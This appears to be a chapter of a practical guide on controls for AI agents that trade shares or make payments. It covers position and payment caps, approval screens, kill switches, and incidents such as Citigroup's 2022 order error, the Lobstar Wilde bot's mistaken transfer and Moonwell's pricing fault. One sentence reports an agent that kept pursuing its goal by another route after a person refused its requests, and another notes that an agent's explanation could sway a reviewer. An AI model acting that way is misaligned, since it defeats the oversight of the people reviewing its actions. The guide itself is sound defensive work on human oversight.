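The trader then checked a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

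At 8:56 a warning box opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks. One soft block applied to the value of the whole basket, but its message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A second box showed the true value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

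| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Confirmed by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended, and unsold when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold on European exchanges | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

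The algorithm was supposed to spread the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. An index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4% by then, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Automatic controls stopped about $418 billion of the basket, or 94%. The people who could have stopped the rest all missed the mistake at first. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The trader found the mistake by checking a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one.

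A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented all the sales, according to the FCA. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Eleven days after the incident, the firm added one set at $4 billion.

The case also shows that a correct figure on the screen may not be enough. The second box displayed $196 billion, about 3,400 times the $58 million the trader intended, but did not compare the two. The person who typed the order also confirmed it, and may have seen what they expected to see. The reviewer of an AI agent's orders should be someone who did not write the strategy and does not depend on its profits.

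### Orders that always need approval

The calculation at the start of this section uses an error rate from normal trading, which may be far too low when conditions change. The firm should therefore require approval in the following cases, whatever the result of the calculation.

| Case | Example | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| First trade in a new asset | The risk function has just added a share to the permitted list | The ticker belongs to the intended company, and the trade fits the strategy |
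| Irreversible action | The agent wants to accept a company's offer to buy back its shares | The firm understands the terms and wants to give up the shares |
| Raised limit | The agent sends its first order above the old cap | The risk function approved the increase, and the order needs it |
| Conflicting data | Two price feeds differ by more than 1% | A third source confirms the price |
| Restart after a halt | The agent sends its first order after reaching the daily loss limit | Staff have found the cause and corrected it |

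A share should count as "new" only if it was added to the permitted list after the tests. If "new" meant any share the agent had not yet bought, the reviewer could get up to 500 requests in the first weeks and would probably stop reading them carefully. A reviewer's approval of one order does not replace retesting the algorithm. ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting when a firm uses an algorithm for new instruments, changes its risk thresholds or replaces a data feed.

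If the agent buys shares by mistake, it can usually sell them at a small cost. A better-informed second look is more useful for decisions that cannot be reversed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for such requests. The firm should block any irreversible action that the agent does not need.

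Raised limits need attention because firms tend to forget them. In March 2020, Citigroup raised the price movement at which its algorithm suspended a share order from 5% to 15%, because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error in May 2022. If the limit had still been 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders. Someone who reviews the first order above a new limit can ask whether the reason for the increase still applies.

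Conflicting data can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. The Citigroup trader relied on a value that the system had calculated even though a price was missing. The software should therefore reject any order with a missing price instead of asking someone to approve it.

After a halt, one approval can prevent many bad orders. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the original fault is still present, and that it would spoil the rest of the day's 20 orders, costing about $10,400 (the earlier estimate for such a day). Even a reviewer who notices the fault only one time in ten saves an average of 0.2 × $10,400 × 0.1 = $208, far more than the $6 cost. The same applies to individual suspended orders. One Citigroup desk had the authority to release them back to the market, and 242 of them were wrong that morning.

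### When approval is too slow

A person cannot usefully review orders that arrive faster than anyone can read them. If a fault makes the agent send ten orders a minute and each review takes two minutes, every minute of orders creates 20 minutes of work. After half an hour, the reviewer would be nine and a half hours behind. A cap on the number of orders stops the excess even if nobody has noticed the fault.

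Approval also works badly for sales that reduce risk. If a share is falling after bad news, every minute spent waiting for approval can add to the loss, so the agent should be able to sell shares it holds without asking.

Prices also change while an order waits. With 2% daily volatility, a share typically moves about 0.23% in five minutes, or $23 on a $10,000 order. The move may help or hurt the firm, but either way the reviewer is no longer approving the trade the agent proposed. An approval should therefore expire after a few minutes. If no reviewer is on duty, the order should lapse (item 15 of the sample checklist).

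Where review is too slow, a smaller limit often protects the firm better. Cutting the position cap from $10,000 to $5,000 halves the loss from a mistaken order at the cap. A reviewer who catches one mistake in ten reduces the average loss by only a tenth.

The firm could also approve a plan instead of individual orders. Each morning, the agent would list the shares it might buy and the most it would spend on each, and code would reject any purchase outside the approved list. People seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of those users may have wanted a different plan, so the figures do not prove that people catch more mistakes when reviewing plans.

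*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send only the rest to a person, a sequence that suits a trading firm. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

### What the approval screen must show

Suppose the agent holds 60 shares of a company, has an open order for 30 more at $50, and wants to buy another 100. The two price feeds disagree, so the order needs approval. The reviewer might see this:

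| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Reason for review | Price feeds differ by 1.2%: $50.00 and $50.60 |
| Order | Buy 100 shares at no more than $50.20 |
| Position now | 60 shares, $3,000 |
| Position if all orders fill | 190 shares, $9,520 |
| Maximum loss on this order, from the broker | $5,020 |
| Loss on the whole position after a 20% fall | $1,904 |
| Time left to approve | 4 minutes |

The maximum loss should come from the broker, because the agent may have misunderstood its own order. If the broker doesn't supply the figure, the firm's control software can calculate it from the order. An independent figure matters most for options. Wang and Saxena note that a spread without its protective leg looks like a routine trade that collects a premium. A reviewer who sees "receive $100" may approve it, but would have a reason to stop if the request showed "maximum loss $9,900". Approval alone is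 therefore weak protection at TradeStation, which requires explicit confirmation of orders but still permits trades with unlimited losses.

The change in position helps the reviewer notice when an order that looks reasonable alone is one of several. Here, a $5,020 purchase would bring the position close to its $10,000 cap.

The agent should not write the order summary that the reviewer reads. In one sample prompt on Interactive Brokers' website, the customer asks the AI to list details such as the quantity, limit price, estimated value and available cash before it prepares an order. That list omits the maximum loss and the existing position, and any mistake the AI has made may also appear in its summary. The agent's explanation could also persuade a reviewer to accept a bad order. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for this reason. A firm could show a human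 reviewer the explanation only after the reviewer has read the order.

The agent must also be unable to give the confirmation itself. tastytrade tells customers that placing or changing an order requires a separate confirmation, but the agent can complete the broker's trial-run check alone. Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as an app on the reviewer's phone. The confirmation should include a digest, a short code calculated from all the order's details. If the agent gets approval for 100 shares and then sends an order for 1,000, the digest no longer matches and the broker can reject the order.

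The reviewer needs more than one way to respond. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user can approve, edit or reject an action. If the reviewer edits an order, it should go through every automatic control again, because the reviewer may have made a typing error. The reviewer should also have to decide on each order separately, so that nobody can dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

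A rejection has to cover more than the exact order. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued in another way. A trading agent might respond to a rejected purchase of 100 shares by proposing 90. The software could block further purchases of that stock for the rest of the day unless the reviewer allows them.

### Approved orders under the EU rules

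In ESMA's view, the EU's algorithmic trading rules still apply to an algorithm's order when a person approves it. The rules do not apply if the software only points out an investment opportunity, a person decides all the terms, and no algorithm carries out the trade. Clicking "approve" on the agent's price and quantity does not count as deciding them.

The example firm should also apply its automatic controls to approved orders and rerun the checks after approval, because the price or the agent's position may have changed while the order waited.

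## Caps and approvals for tools that pay or transfer money

An agent that pays the wrong person can lose the whole amount, because the payer is left with nothing to sell. The example firm's $10,000 cap on share positions is meant to limit an overnight loss to $2,000. To limit the loss from a mistaken payment to the same amount, the firm would have to cap each payment at $2,000.

The recipient matters as much as the amount. A cardholder can often dispute a card payment, and a bank can sometimes recover a transfer if the sender reports the error quickly. But nobody can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer, so the sender depends on the recipient to return the money. When a firm sets its limits, it should assume that it will recover nothing.

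### Limits for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent makes about ten payments a day, worth $2,000 in total, and the company is willing to lose up to $5,000.

| Control | Setting | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | $5,000 in a separate account, with no overdraft | Losses after someone refills the account |
| Cap per payment | $1,000 | Many small wrong payments |
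| Cap per day | $2,500 | A fault that lasts for several days |
| Approved recipients | 40 suppliers, identified by account number | The wrong amount sent to the right supplier |
| Delay for a new recipient | 24 hours, with an alert to a second person | A false supplier that this person accepts |
| Units check | The amount sent must equal the amount on the invoice | An invoice that is itself wrong |

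The daily cap and the account balance both limit the loss from a fault. If staff compare payments with invoices every working morning, a fault on a Monday costs at most $2,500. A fault that starts on a Friday could use three daily caps, or $7,500, before anyone checks, but the account runs out at $5,000. An automatic top-up would remove this protection, so a person should check recent payments before refilling the account.

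The cap per payment also determines which payments need a person's approval. On the first set of assumptions in the previous section, review is worth its cost when a mistake would lose more than $1,200. That threshold corresponded to a $6,000 share order in the previous section and corresponds to a $1,200 payment here. The company could let the agent make payments of up to $1,000 without approval and have a person approve anything larger.

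The agent should not be able to add recipients. A supplier's new bank account should count as a new recipient, because fraudsters often email companies to say that a supplier's details have changed, and an agent that reads email may act on the message. During the 24-hour delay, the second person can phone the supplier on a number the company already has. Since 9 October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a check that the recipient's name matches the account, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The check can catch a mistyped account number, but not a false invoice that gives the fraudster's real name and account.

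A list of recipients can also raise the total limit without anyone noticing. If each of five suppliers has its own $1,000 budget, the agent can spend $5,000, and adding a sixth supplier raises this to $6,000 even though nobody has changed a budget. The payments company Dakota guards against this by letting customers add a recipient to an agent's spending rule only if the rule also caps the total amount or the number of payments.

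Unit errors are easy to make because payment software often records money in cents. A $250 invoice is recorded as 25,000 cents, and a program that reads this number as dollars will try to pay $25,000. The $1,000 cap would block that payment but would let the program pay $500 on a $5 invoice, so the software should compare the final amount with the invoice. Crypto tokens need more care because different tokens use different numbers of decimal places.

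### Lobstar Wilde, 22 February 2026

The crypto bot Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a tip of about $300 but sent some 52 million tokens instead. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by its builder Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), gives the fullest account of the error. After the bot went live, strangers created a cryptocurrency named after it and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The bot began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged for money online.

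On the day of the transfer, Pash found that the bot had stopped working. Its conversation history contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every request. Pash had to start a new session. The agent software normally prompts a bot to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but this step did not run because the session had crashed.

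The bot reread its old messages and resumed its tipping habit, but it did not learn that it already owned the 5%. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (about $320 of cryptocurrency at the time) to treat an uncle's tetanus, the bot bought about $300 of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent everything.

Others blame a decimal error. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot tried to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) says the bot misinterpreted the request. Pash's explanation is the most convincing because the bot sent its entire holding of the token, and multiplying a small tip by 1,000 would have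 matched that amount only by coincidence. Pash could also examine the bot's records, although nobody else appears to have confirmed Pash's account.

The size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts them at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer, while Finance Magnates gives roughly $250,000. The recipient sold within about 15 minutes and reportedly got only $40,000, or 9% of the higher figure, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. SolanaFloor says the recipient sold all of the tokens, but Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) says only some were sold. Pash would have had the same trouble selling quickly, so $441,000 probably overstates the loss.

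A $500 cap on each transfer, enforced in code outside the bot, would have blocked the mistaken transfer whichever explanation is right. Even at $40,000, the transfer was 80 times the cap. The table compares this cap with other controls.

| Control | Ordinary $300 tip | Transfer of 52 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $500 cap per transfer | Allows | Blocks |
| Approved recipients only | Blocks, because the bot tips strangers | Blocks |
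| Amount sent must match the amount just bought | Allows | Blocks, if Pash's explanation is right |
| Starting balance of $50,000 | Allows | Allows, because the tokens arrived later |
| Written instruction to "make no mistakes" | Allows | Allows |

The software needs the token's price to enforce a cap on a transfer's value, and it should reject the transfer if it has no price. The owner could also cap the number of tokens. A cap per transfer would not limit the total sent through repeated tips, so the bot also needed a daily cap.

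The starting balance failed as a limit because other people could pay into the wallet. If an agent can receive money, software should regularly move anything above the acceptable loss to an account the agent cannot use. A person's involvement did not help either, because Pash restarted the bot and told it to carry on without making sure it had accurate information about what was in the wallet.

### Who sets the cap and who enforces it

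Several systems now let a customer give an agent limited permission to spend. The most important question is whether the spending cap still applies when the agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

**Robinhood's agent card** has been available to Gold Card holders since 27 May 2026. The agent gets a separate virtual card with a spending limit that "only you control", according to Robinhood's launch announcement (2026). Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that the agent can read the card's settings, while the customer edits them in the banking app. The customer either approves every purchase or sets a monthly limit. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* also describes an option to require approval only above a certain amount, but Robinhood's help page does not mention it.

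Robinhood's help page describes no cap per purchase and no list of permitted shops, so a single purchase could use up the whole month's limit. The agent also receives the actual card number, so an attacker might trick it into entering that number on a fraudulent site. Customers should therefore set the monthly limit no higher than the amount they can afford to lose. If the limit resets on the first of the month, a fault that begins the day before could cost twice the limit. Robinhood holds the customer responsible for whatever the agent buys.

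**Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)** is an open standard for recording what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. The record is called a mandate, and the customer signs it digitally. A purchase might go like this:

1. The customer asks the agent to buy a particular pair of shoes for no more than $200, and the agent drafts a mandate with that cap, the name of the shop and an expiry time one hour away.
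2. A separate screen shows the mandate to the customer, who signs it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not allow a language model to run this screen.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and signs a second mandate for that exact purchase.
4. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment against the customer's limits, as does the card network where one is involved. The shop checks the items.

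These checks must run in ordinary code. If the agent changed the cap from $200 to $2,000 after the customer signed, the signature would no longer match. But the agent writes the draft, so it could set the cap at $2,000 from the start, and a customer who signed without reading would authorise it. A shop that is unsure what the customer wants can also require the customer to return and confirm.

For repeated payments, the customer can set a total budget, and whoever checks the mandate has to keep a running total. Each budget covers only its own mandate, so two mandates with budgets of $1,000 each allow $2,000 of spending.

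AP2's *Payment Mandate* is also inconsistent about units. It defines the largest permitted payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, when a limit of $100.50 should be 10050. Its example of a total budget is 1000.00, and it does not specify whether this is in dollars or cents. If one company's software writes a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and another's reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. A tester can find this fault by setting a $1,000 budget and attempting a payment that would bring the total to $1,000.01.

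AP2 protects a customer only if the agent, the card provider and the shop have all adopted it. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, it supports card payments first, with bank transfers planned for later. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. Work on the protocol continues there, so details may change.

**Visa Intelligent Commerce** and **Mastercard Agent Pay** both give the agent a token, a substitute for the card number that the card's owner can cancel without cancelling the card. Before using either, a customer should find out whether the network or the card issuer checks every payment against the spending cap. A cap enforced only by the shopping app would not stop payments the agent makes outside it.

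**Crypto wallets** don't limit transfers by default, so anyone who holds a wallet's private key can send everything in it. Some wallets are programs on a blockchain that can reject transfers above a cap. Some services instead hold the key and apply the customer's rules before signing a transfer. In both cases, the agent needs its own restricted key, because the owner's key could also let it change the rules. Coinbase offers a simpler option, a separate sub-account for agents, where the agent can lose only what the customer puts in.

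| System | Who sets the cap | Who enforces it | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood agent card | Customer, in the banking app | Robinhood | No, it can only read the settings |
| AP2 | Customer, by signing a mandate the agent drafts | Card provider and, where involved, the network | Not after the customer signs |
| Dakota | A person or system with signing rights | Dakota | Only if it has signing rights |
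| Coinbase for Agents | Customer | Coinbase | Not described in the disclosures Finder reviewed |

### The EU's fraud-rate thresholds

EU law offers a model for basing payment limits on a measured record. Customers who pay online must normally prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, which is called strong customer authentication. A payment provider may skip this check for a payment that seems low-risk, but only up to an amount that depends on the provider's fraud rate. Larger payments can still go ahead if the customer authenticates them, so the threshold works like the amount above which a person must approve an agent's payment.

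The first three columns below come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017). These thresholds still apply. The last column is the payment multiplied by the card fraud rate.

| Largest payment without authentication | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Average fraud loss on a card payment of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 |
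| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 |

The EU regulation (EUR-Lex) defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type. Providers calculate it over 90 days and count fraud even if they recover the money.

A provider that handles €200 million of online card payments in 90 days, of which €100,000 is fraudulent, has a fraud rate of 0.05%. This is below 0.06%, so the provider can skip authentication for card payments of up to €250. To reach the €500 threshold, it would have to cut fraud to €20,000.

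If fraud rises to €140,000, the rate is 0.07%, and the provider must report this to its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it must stop using the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It can continue below €100, because 0.07% is still under 0.13%. The provider can use the higher threshold again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has notified the regulator and supplied the evidence.

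New EU payment rules will probably keep this system, but the numbers may change. The European Parliament plans to vote on the rules around 14 December 2026, and The Paypers expects most of them to apply from late 2028 or 2029. The lawyers Zammit and Savona report that the agreed text clarifies how the exemption works. According to Sartor and Orban's *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), the European Banking Authority must write new technical standards, including criteria for exemptions, within 12 months of the law taking effect.

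The new rules also require providers to be able to delay suspicious payments and to let customers set their own transaction limits, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*. Both would be useful for agents, because the bank would enforce the cap and the agent could not override it.

### Could fraud rates set limits for agents?

The same arithmetic could set a cap for an agent. The EU's card thresholds keep the average fraud loss at or below 15 cents a payment. If the company's agent made 300 payments in 30 working days without an error, its true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, keeping the average loss to 15 cents would limit each payment to €15 (€0.15 ÷ 0.01). Most invoices are larger than that, so the company has to base its $1,000 cap on its loss budget and its list of approved suppliers.

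A longer record would justify a higher cap, but one company would need years to build it. Under the 3/*n* rule, a company needs about 2,300 error-free payments to show an error rate below 0.13%, which takes 230 working days at ten payments a day. Showing a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 payments, or 3,000 working days. These figures assume that errors are independent and payments are of similar size.

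A bank or card network could get enough data by combining the records of many customers' agents. It would need a separate record for each model and version, because an update could introduce the same fault into thousands of agents at once, and the old version's record would not show it.

The provider would also have to count payments that agents send to the wrong recipient. The EU's rate covers unauthorised and fraudulent payments, but a mistaken payment may be neither if the customer had given the agent permission to pay. A provider could therefore report very little fraud while its customers' agents regularly paid the wrong people.

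Measuring errors by value, as the EU does with fraud, makes sense for agents because one large error can outweigh many correct payments. If Lobstar Wilde had sent 1,000 correct tips of $300 before its mistake, its error rate would have been 0.1% by number but about 60% by value, using the $441,000 figure. However, a provider can exceed the EU's fraud rate for two quarters before it loses the exemption. An agent that makes ten payments each working day would send about 1,300 in that time, so a company should lower its agent's cap on the day it finds a serious error.

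## Raising limits, stopping the tool and approving it again after changes

Before the first live trade, the firm should decide what evidence would justify raising the agent's limits. Otherwise it will probably raise them after a profitable month. The rule below depends on how many clean orders the agent has sent, whether or not they made money.

### A rule for increases

After *n* clean orders, the error rate could still be about 3/*n*. An agent that sends *m* orders a day could therefore make up to 3*m*/*n* errors a day. If the firm accepts an average loss of *B* dollars a day from errors, the most that each bad order may lose is:

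permitted loss per bad order = *B* × *n* ÷ (3*m*)

The table uses a *B* of $2,000 and 100 orders a day. The last column assumes, as before, that a share can fall 20% overnight.

| Clean orders | Highest likely error rate | Permitted loss per bad order | Position cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $50,000 |

In the last row, one bad order could use up the example firm's whole $10,000 loss budget. The formula controls only the average loss, so the firm also has to keep its earlier rule that it may lose no more than a fifth of the budget on any one company. To allow a $4,000 loss, it would first have to increase the budget to $20,000. The caps for volatile and thinly traded shares still apply.

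A *B* of $2,000 is too high for this firm because errors could exhaust the budget in five days. If the firm wants the budget to last 50 days, *B* is $200. At 20 orders a day, the firm can then allow a loss of $1,000 after 300 clean orders and $2,000 after 600. The agent therefore needs 30 clean trading days, which can be days of paper trading, to justify even its $10,000 starting cap.

If the firm doubles the number of orders a day, the permitted loss halves. The firm can use a better record to justify either larger orders or more orders a day, but not both.

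A cautious risk manager would count clean days instead of orders. The permitted loss for a bad day is then *B* × days ÷ 3. After 30 clean days this is again $2,000, but it must cover all the day's orders together. Five full positions in the wrong shares would typically lose about $1,400, from a 2% price move on $50,000 plus $400 in trading costs. The starting limits therefore pass this stricter test on an ordinary day, but not if the shares fall 20% overnight.

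The risk manager should apply the rule on dates the firm has fixed in advance, and should not more than double a cap at one time. If the agent makes one error and the firm does not change the software, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which cuts the permitted loss by more than a third. If the firm repairs the software, *n* resets to zero.

### Profits and calm markets

Profit is a poor reason to raise a limit because luck can produce it. Suppose an agent has no skill and makes money in half of all months. If the firm doubles the agent's limits after each profitable month, they have a one-in-eight chance of being eight times as large after three months. The $10,000 cap would then be $80,000, and a 20% overnight fall would cost $16,000. If the firm had ten such agents, each trading independently, the chance of at least one reaching the $80,000 cap would be about 74%, and the firm would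 probably think that agent was the best of the ten.

The risk manager should record an error even when it makes money, such as when the agent buys the wrong company's shares and they rise 5%.

A clean record in a calm period is weak evidence that a tool will work in a crisis. If one trading day in 100 is a crisis day, a trial of 60 trading days has about a 55% chance of including none. Getting through a single crisis day without failing adds very little evidence, since a tool that fails on most such days could easily get through one.

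Stress tests can fill part of this gap. Some firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) chose test data from periods of market stress and quickly added data from new crises as they happened. The example firm could also set its software to return to the starting limits when volatility rises above anything in the agent's record, and to restore the higher limits when volatility falls again.

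### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks face a similar problem when supervisors let them use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test for these models in 1996. Each day, the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. It then counts how many of 250 trading days had a larger loss than forecast. An accurate model should produce two or three such days, which supervisors call exceptions.

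| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is accurate | Consequence under the 1996 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | Capital multiplier stays at 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | Multiplier normally rises to between 3.4 and 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | Multiplier rises to 4, and the supervisor presumes the model is faulty |

The bank multiplies its forecast loss by this number to find the capital it needs, so a worse record makes trading more expensive. The Committee's newer standards keep the zones but use multipliers from 1.5 to 2 and a different measure of risk. Under these standards, any trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year also loses permission to use the model.

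The example firm could run a shorter version. Five $10,000 positions with 2% daily volatility, all moving together, should lose more than $2,326 on one day in 100. If that forecast is accurate, a 60-day trial would have at least two of these larger losses, or exceptions, about 12% of the time and at least three about 2% of the time. The firm might freeze all limit increases after two exceptions and return to the starting limits after three.

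A green result is weak evidence that a model is sound. If losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, the bank still has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The test also doesn't measure the size of a loss, so a $2,400 loss and a $10,000 loss each count as one exception. And the multiplier never drops below its base level, however few exceptions a bank has. The firm should likewise use the test to hold limits down, not to raise them.

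### What should stop the agent automatically

Some problems are too urgent to wait for a review. The settings below would suit the example agent at 20 orders a day.

| Trigger | Setting | Agent's purchases | Agent's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $2,500 in a day, or $10,000 in the whole trial | Stop | Continue |
| Rejected orders | Five in a day | Stop | Stop |
| Stale data | No new price for any share for 30 seconds while the market is open | Stop | Stop |
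| Positions that do not match the broker's record | Any difference that lasts more than a minute | Stop | Stop |

The agent can still sell shares it holds after a loss, because a loss does not prove that the software is faulty. After any of the other three triggers, the agent or its data may be wrong, so its sales may be wrong too. A person can sell through the broker's website until staff find the cause.

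Five rejected orders cost nothing, because none reached the market. But they suggest that the agent has misunderstood something, and the controls may not catch its next mistake. If 8% of the agent's orders normally broke a rule, as GPT-6 Astra's did in one simulation when it had the facts it needed, the agent would reach five rejections on about one day in 50.

The software checks for a price in at least one share because a thinly traded share can go several minutes without a trade. It can catch a single frozen price only by comparing it with a second feed.

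A position mismatch is the most serious of the four. Suppose the firm's record shows 100 shares and the broker's shows 200, because the agent sent an order twice and both orders went through. The position check would then let the agent buy more than its cap allows. The one-minute allowance gives trade reports time to arrive.

EU rules also require both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor trading in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and does not think an IT department has the powers to challenge them. Firms should write down in advance what staff will do about each kind of alert. Staff might stop the algorithm in one share or one market, or stop it entirely with the kill switch.

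### What a kill switch does

A kill switch should take these steps in order:

1. The control software rejects every new order from the agent.
2. It asks the broker to cancel the agent's open orders.
3. It waits for the broker to confirm each cancellation.
4. It compares the firm's positions with the broker's record and sends the result to a person.

If the software cancelled the open orders before blocking new ones, the agent might send them again. The software waits for confirmation because an order can trade before the cancellation arrives. Cancelling a partly completed purchase stops only the rest, and the firm still owns the shares it has already bought.

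Cancelling all orders would also remove the stop-loss orders on shares the firm holds. The example firm should leave these in place and cancel each one only when someone sells the shares it covers. A stop-loss order left active after that sale could later trigger an attempt to sell shares the firm no longer has.

The kill switch should not normally sell the agent's positions. For the example agent, selling $50,000 of large companies' shares would cost about $25 to $100, so a person can make that decision the same day. For a larger tool, a forced sale can be expensive. Under the square-root approximation used earlier, selling $5 million of a share with 2% volatility and $100 million of daily trading would cost about $22,000, and that cost would triple if volatility tripled in a crisis.

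An automatic sale may also repeat the fault that set off the kill switch. If the firm's record shows 200 shares when it holds 100, selling all 200 would create a short position in an account that allows short selling. If the price feed is wrong, the software may accept a very bad price.

Holding positions is more dangerous when the tool has borrowed money or sold options, so a firm with such a tool needs a written plan for reducing its positions that sets the order of sales and the lowest acceptable prices.

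To rehearse the kill switch, the operations manager can have the agent place several small buy orders priced well below the market, then press the switch without warning the staff on duty. The manager should time how long the software takes to block new orders and how long the broker takes to confirm the cancellations. The manager then sends another order with the agent's login to confirm that the software rejects it, and checks that the stop-loss orders are still in place.

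The firm should repeat the drill with the agent's server disconnected, because a kill switch that depends on the agent may fail when the agent does. It should also repeat the drill when the usual operator is away. A firm that buys its tool needs a contract that lets it stop the tool itself. ESMA expects firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent or help.

### Moonwell, 15 February 2026

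Many firms follow the principle that reducing risk should need fewer approvals than adding it. A loss at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service that runs as programs on several blockchains, shows that this principle is useful but sometimes too simple.

Moonwell's borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as collateral. If its value falls too low, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. One type of collateral, a Coinbase token called cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200. On 15 February 2026, an update to Moonwell's price software left out the step that multiplies 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. The software therefore priced cbETH at $1.12, and automated liquidators began taking the collateral almost at once.

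They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the correct price. Moonwell had $1.78 million of bad debt, according to its post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Moonwell separately put net losses at about $2.68 million across roughly 181 borrowers, according to MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026).

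Moonwell's contributors noticed the price error within four minutes and cut the caps on new deposits and borrowing almost to zero, according to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*. They could do this quickly because Moonwell had already voted to let its risk adviser, Anthias Labs, set those caps. But the lower caps did not stop liquidations of existing loans. To correct the price, Moonwell needed a vote and a delay that took five days in total and, according to the post-mortem, "could not be bypassed".

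The delay had a purpose, because anyone who could change a price immediately could also set a false one and steal the collateral. The service needed a quick way to stop liquidations during the vote, and it seems to have had one. In May 2024 Moonwell's members approved a security council, and the Moonwell proposal describes a "pause guardian" that can suspend liquidations without a vote. One sentence of the proposal lets the guardian restart them, but another requires a vote. Published accounts of the loss do not explain why liquidations continued.

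A pause can also lose money, because real bad debts can grow while nobody can liquidate. But when the price was false, pausing for a few hours would almost certainly have cost less than the liquidations did.

Morpho, another lending service, separates the two kinds of power in its software. Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App* describes a role that can lower caps, cancel pending changes and move money back to an idle balance without delay, but cannot raise a cap or put money into a new market. This design follows the principle closely, though lower caps alone would not have protected Moonwell's borrowers. The firm has to check that it has a quick action for each way it could lose money.

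Permission to act quickly also does little good if nobody notices the problem. In August 2026 an attacker pushed up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token that Moonwell accepted as collateral, and borrowed about $8.7 million against it. According to The Defiant, Moonwell announced that it had cut its borrowing caps about two hours after the borrowing began.

In the example firm, anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent or lower a cap without anyone else's approval. Restarting the agent or raising a cap should require approval from the risk manager and a second person. Selling the agent's positions needs a separate rule, because a sale reduces exposure but can lock in a loss at a bad price, as it did for Moonwell's borrowers.

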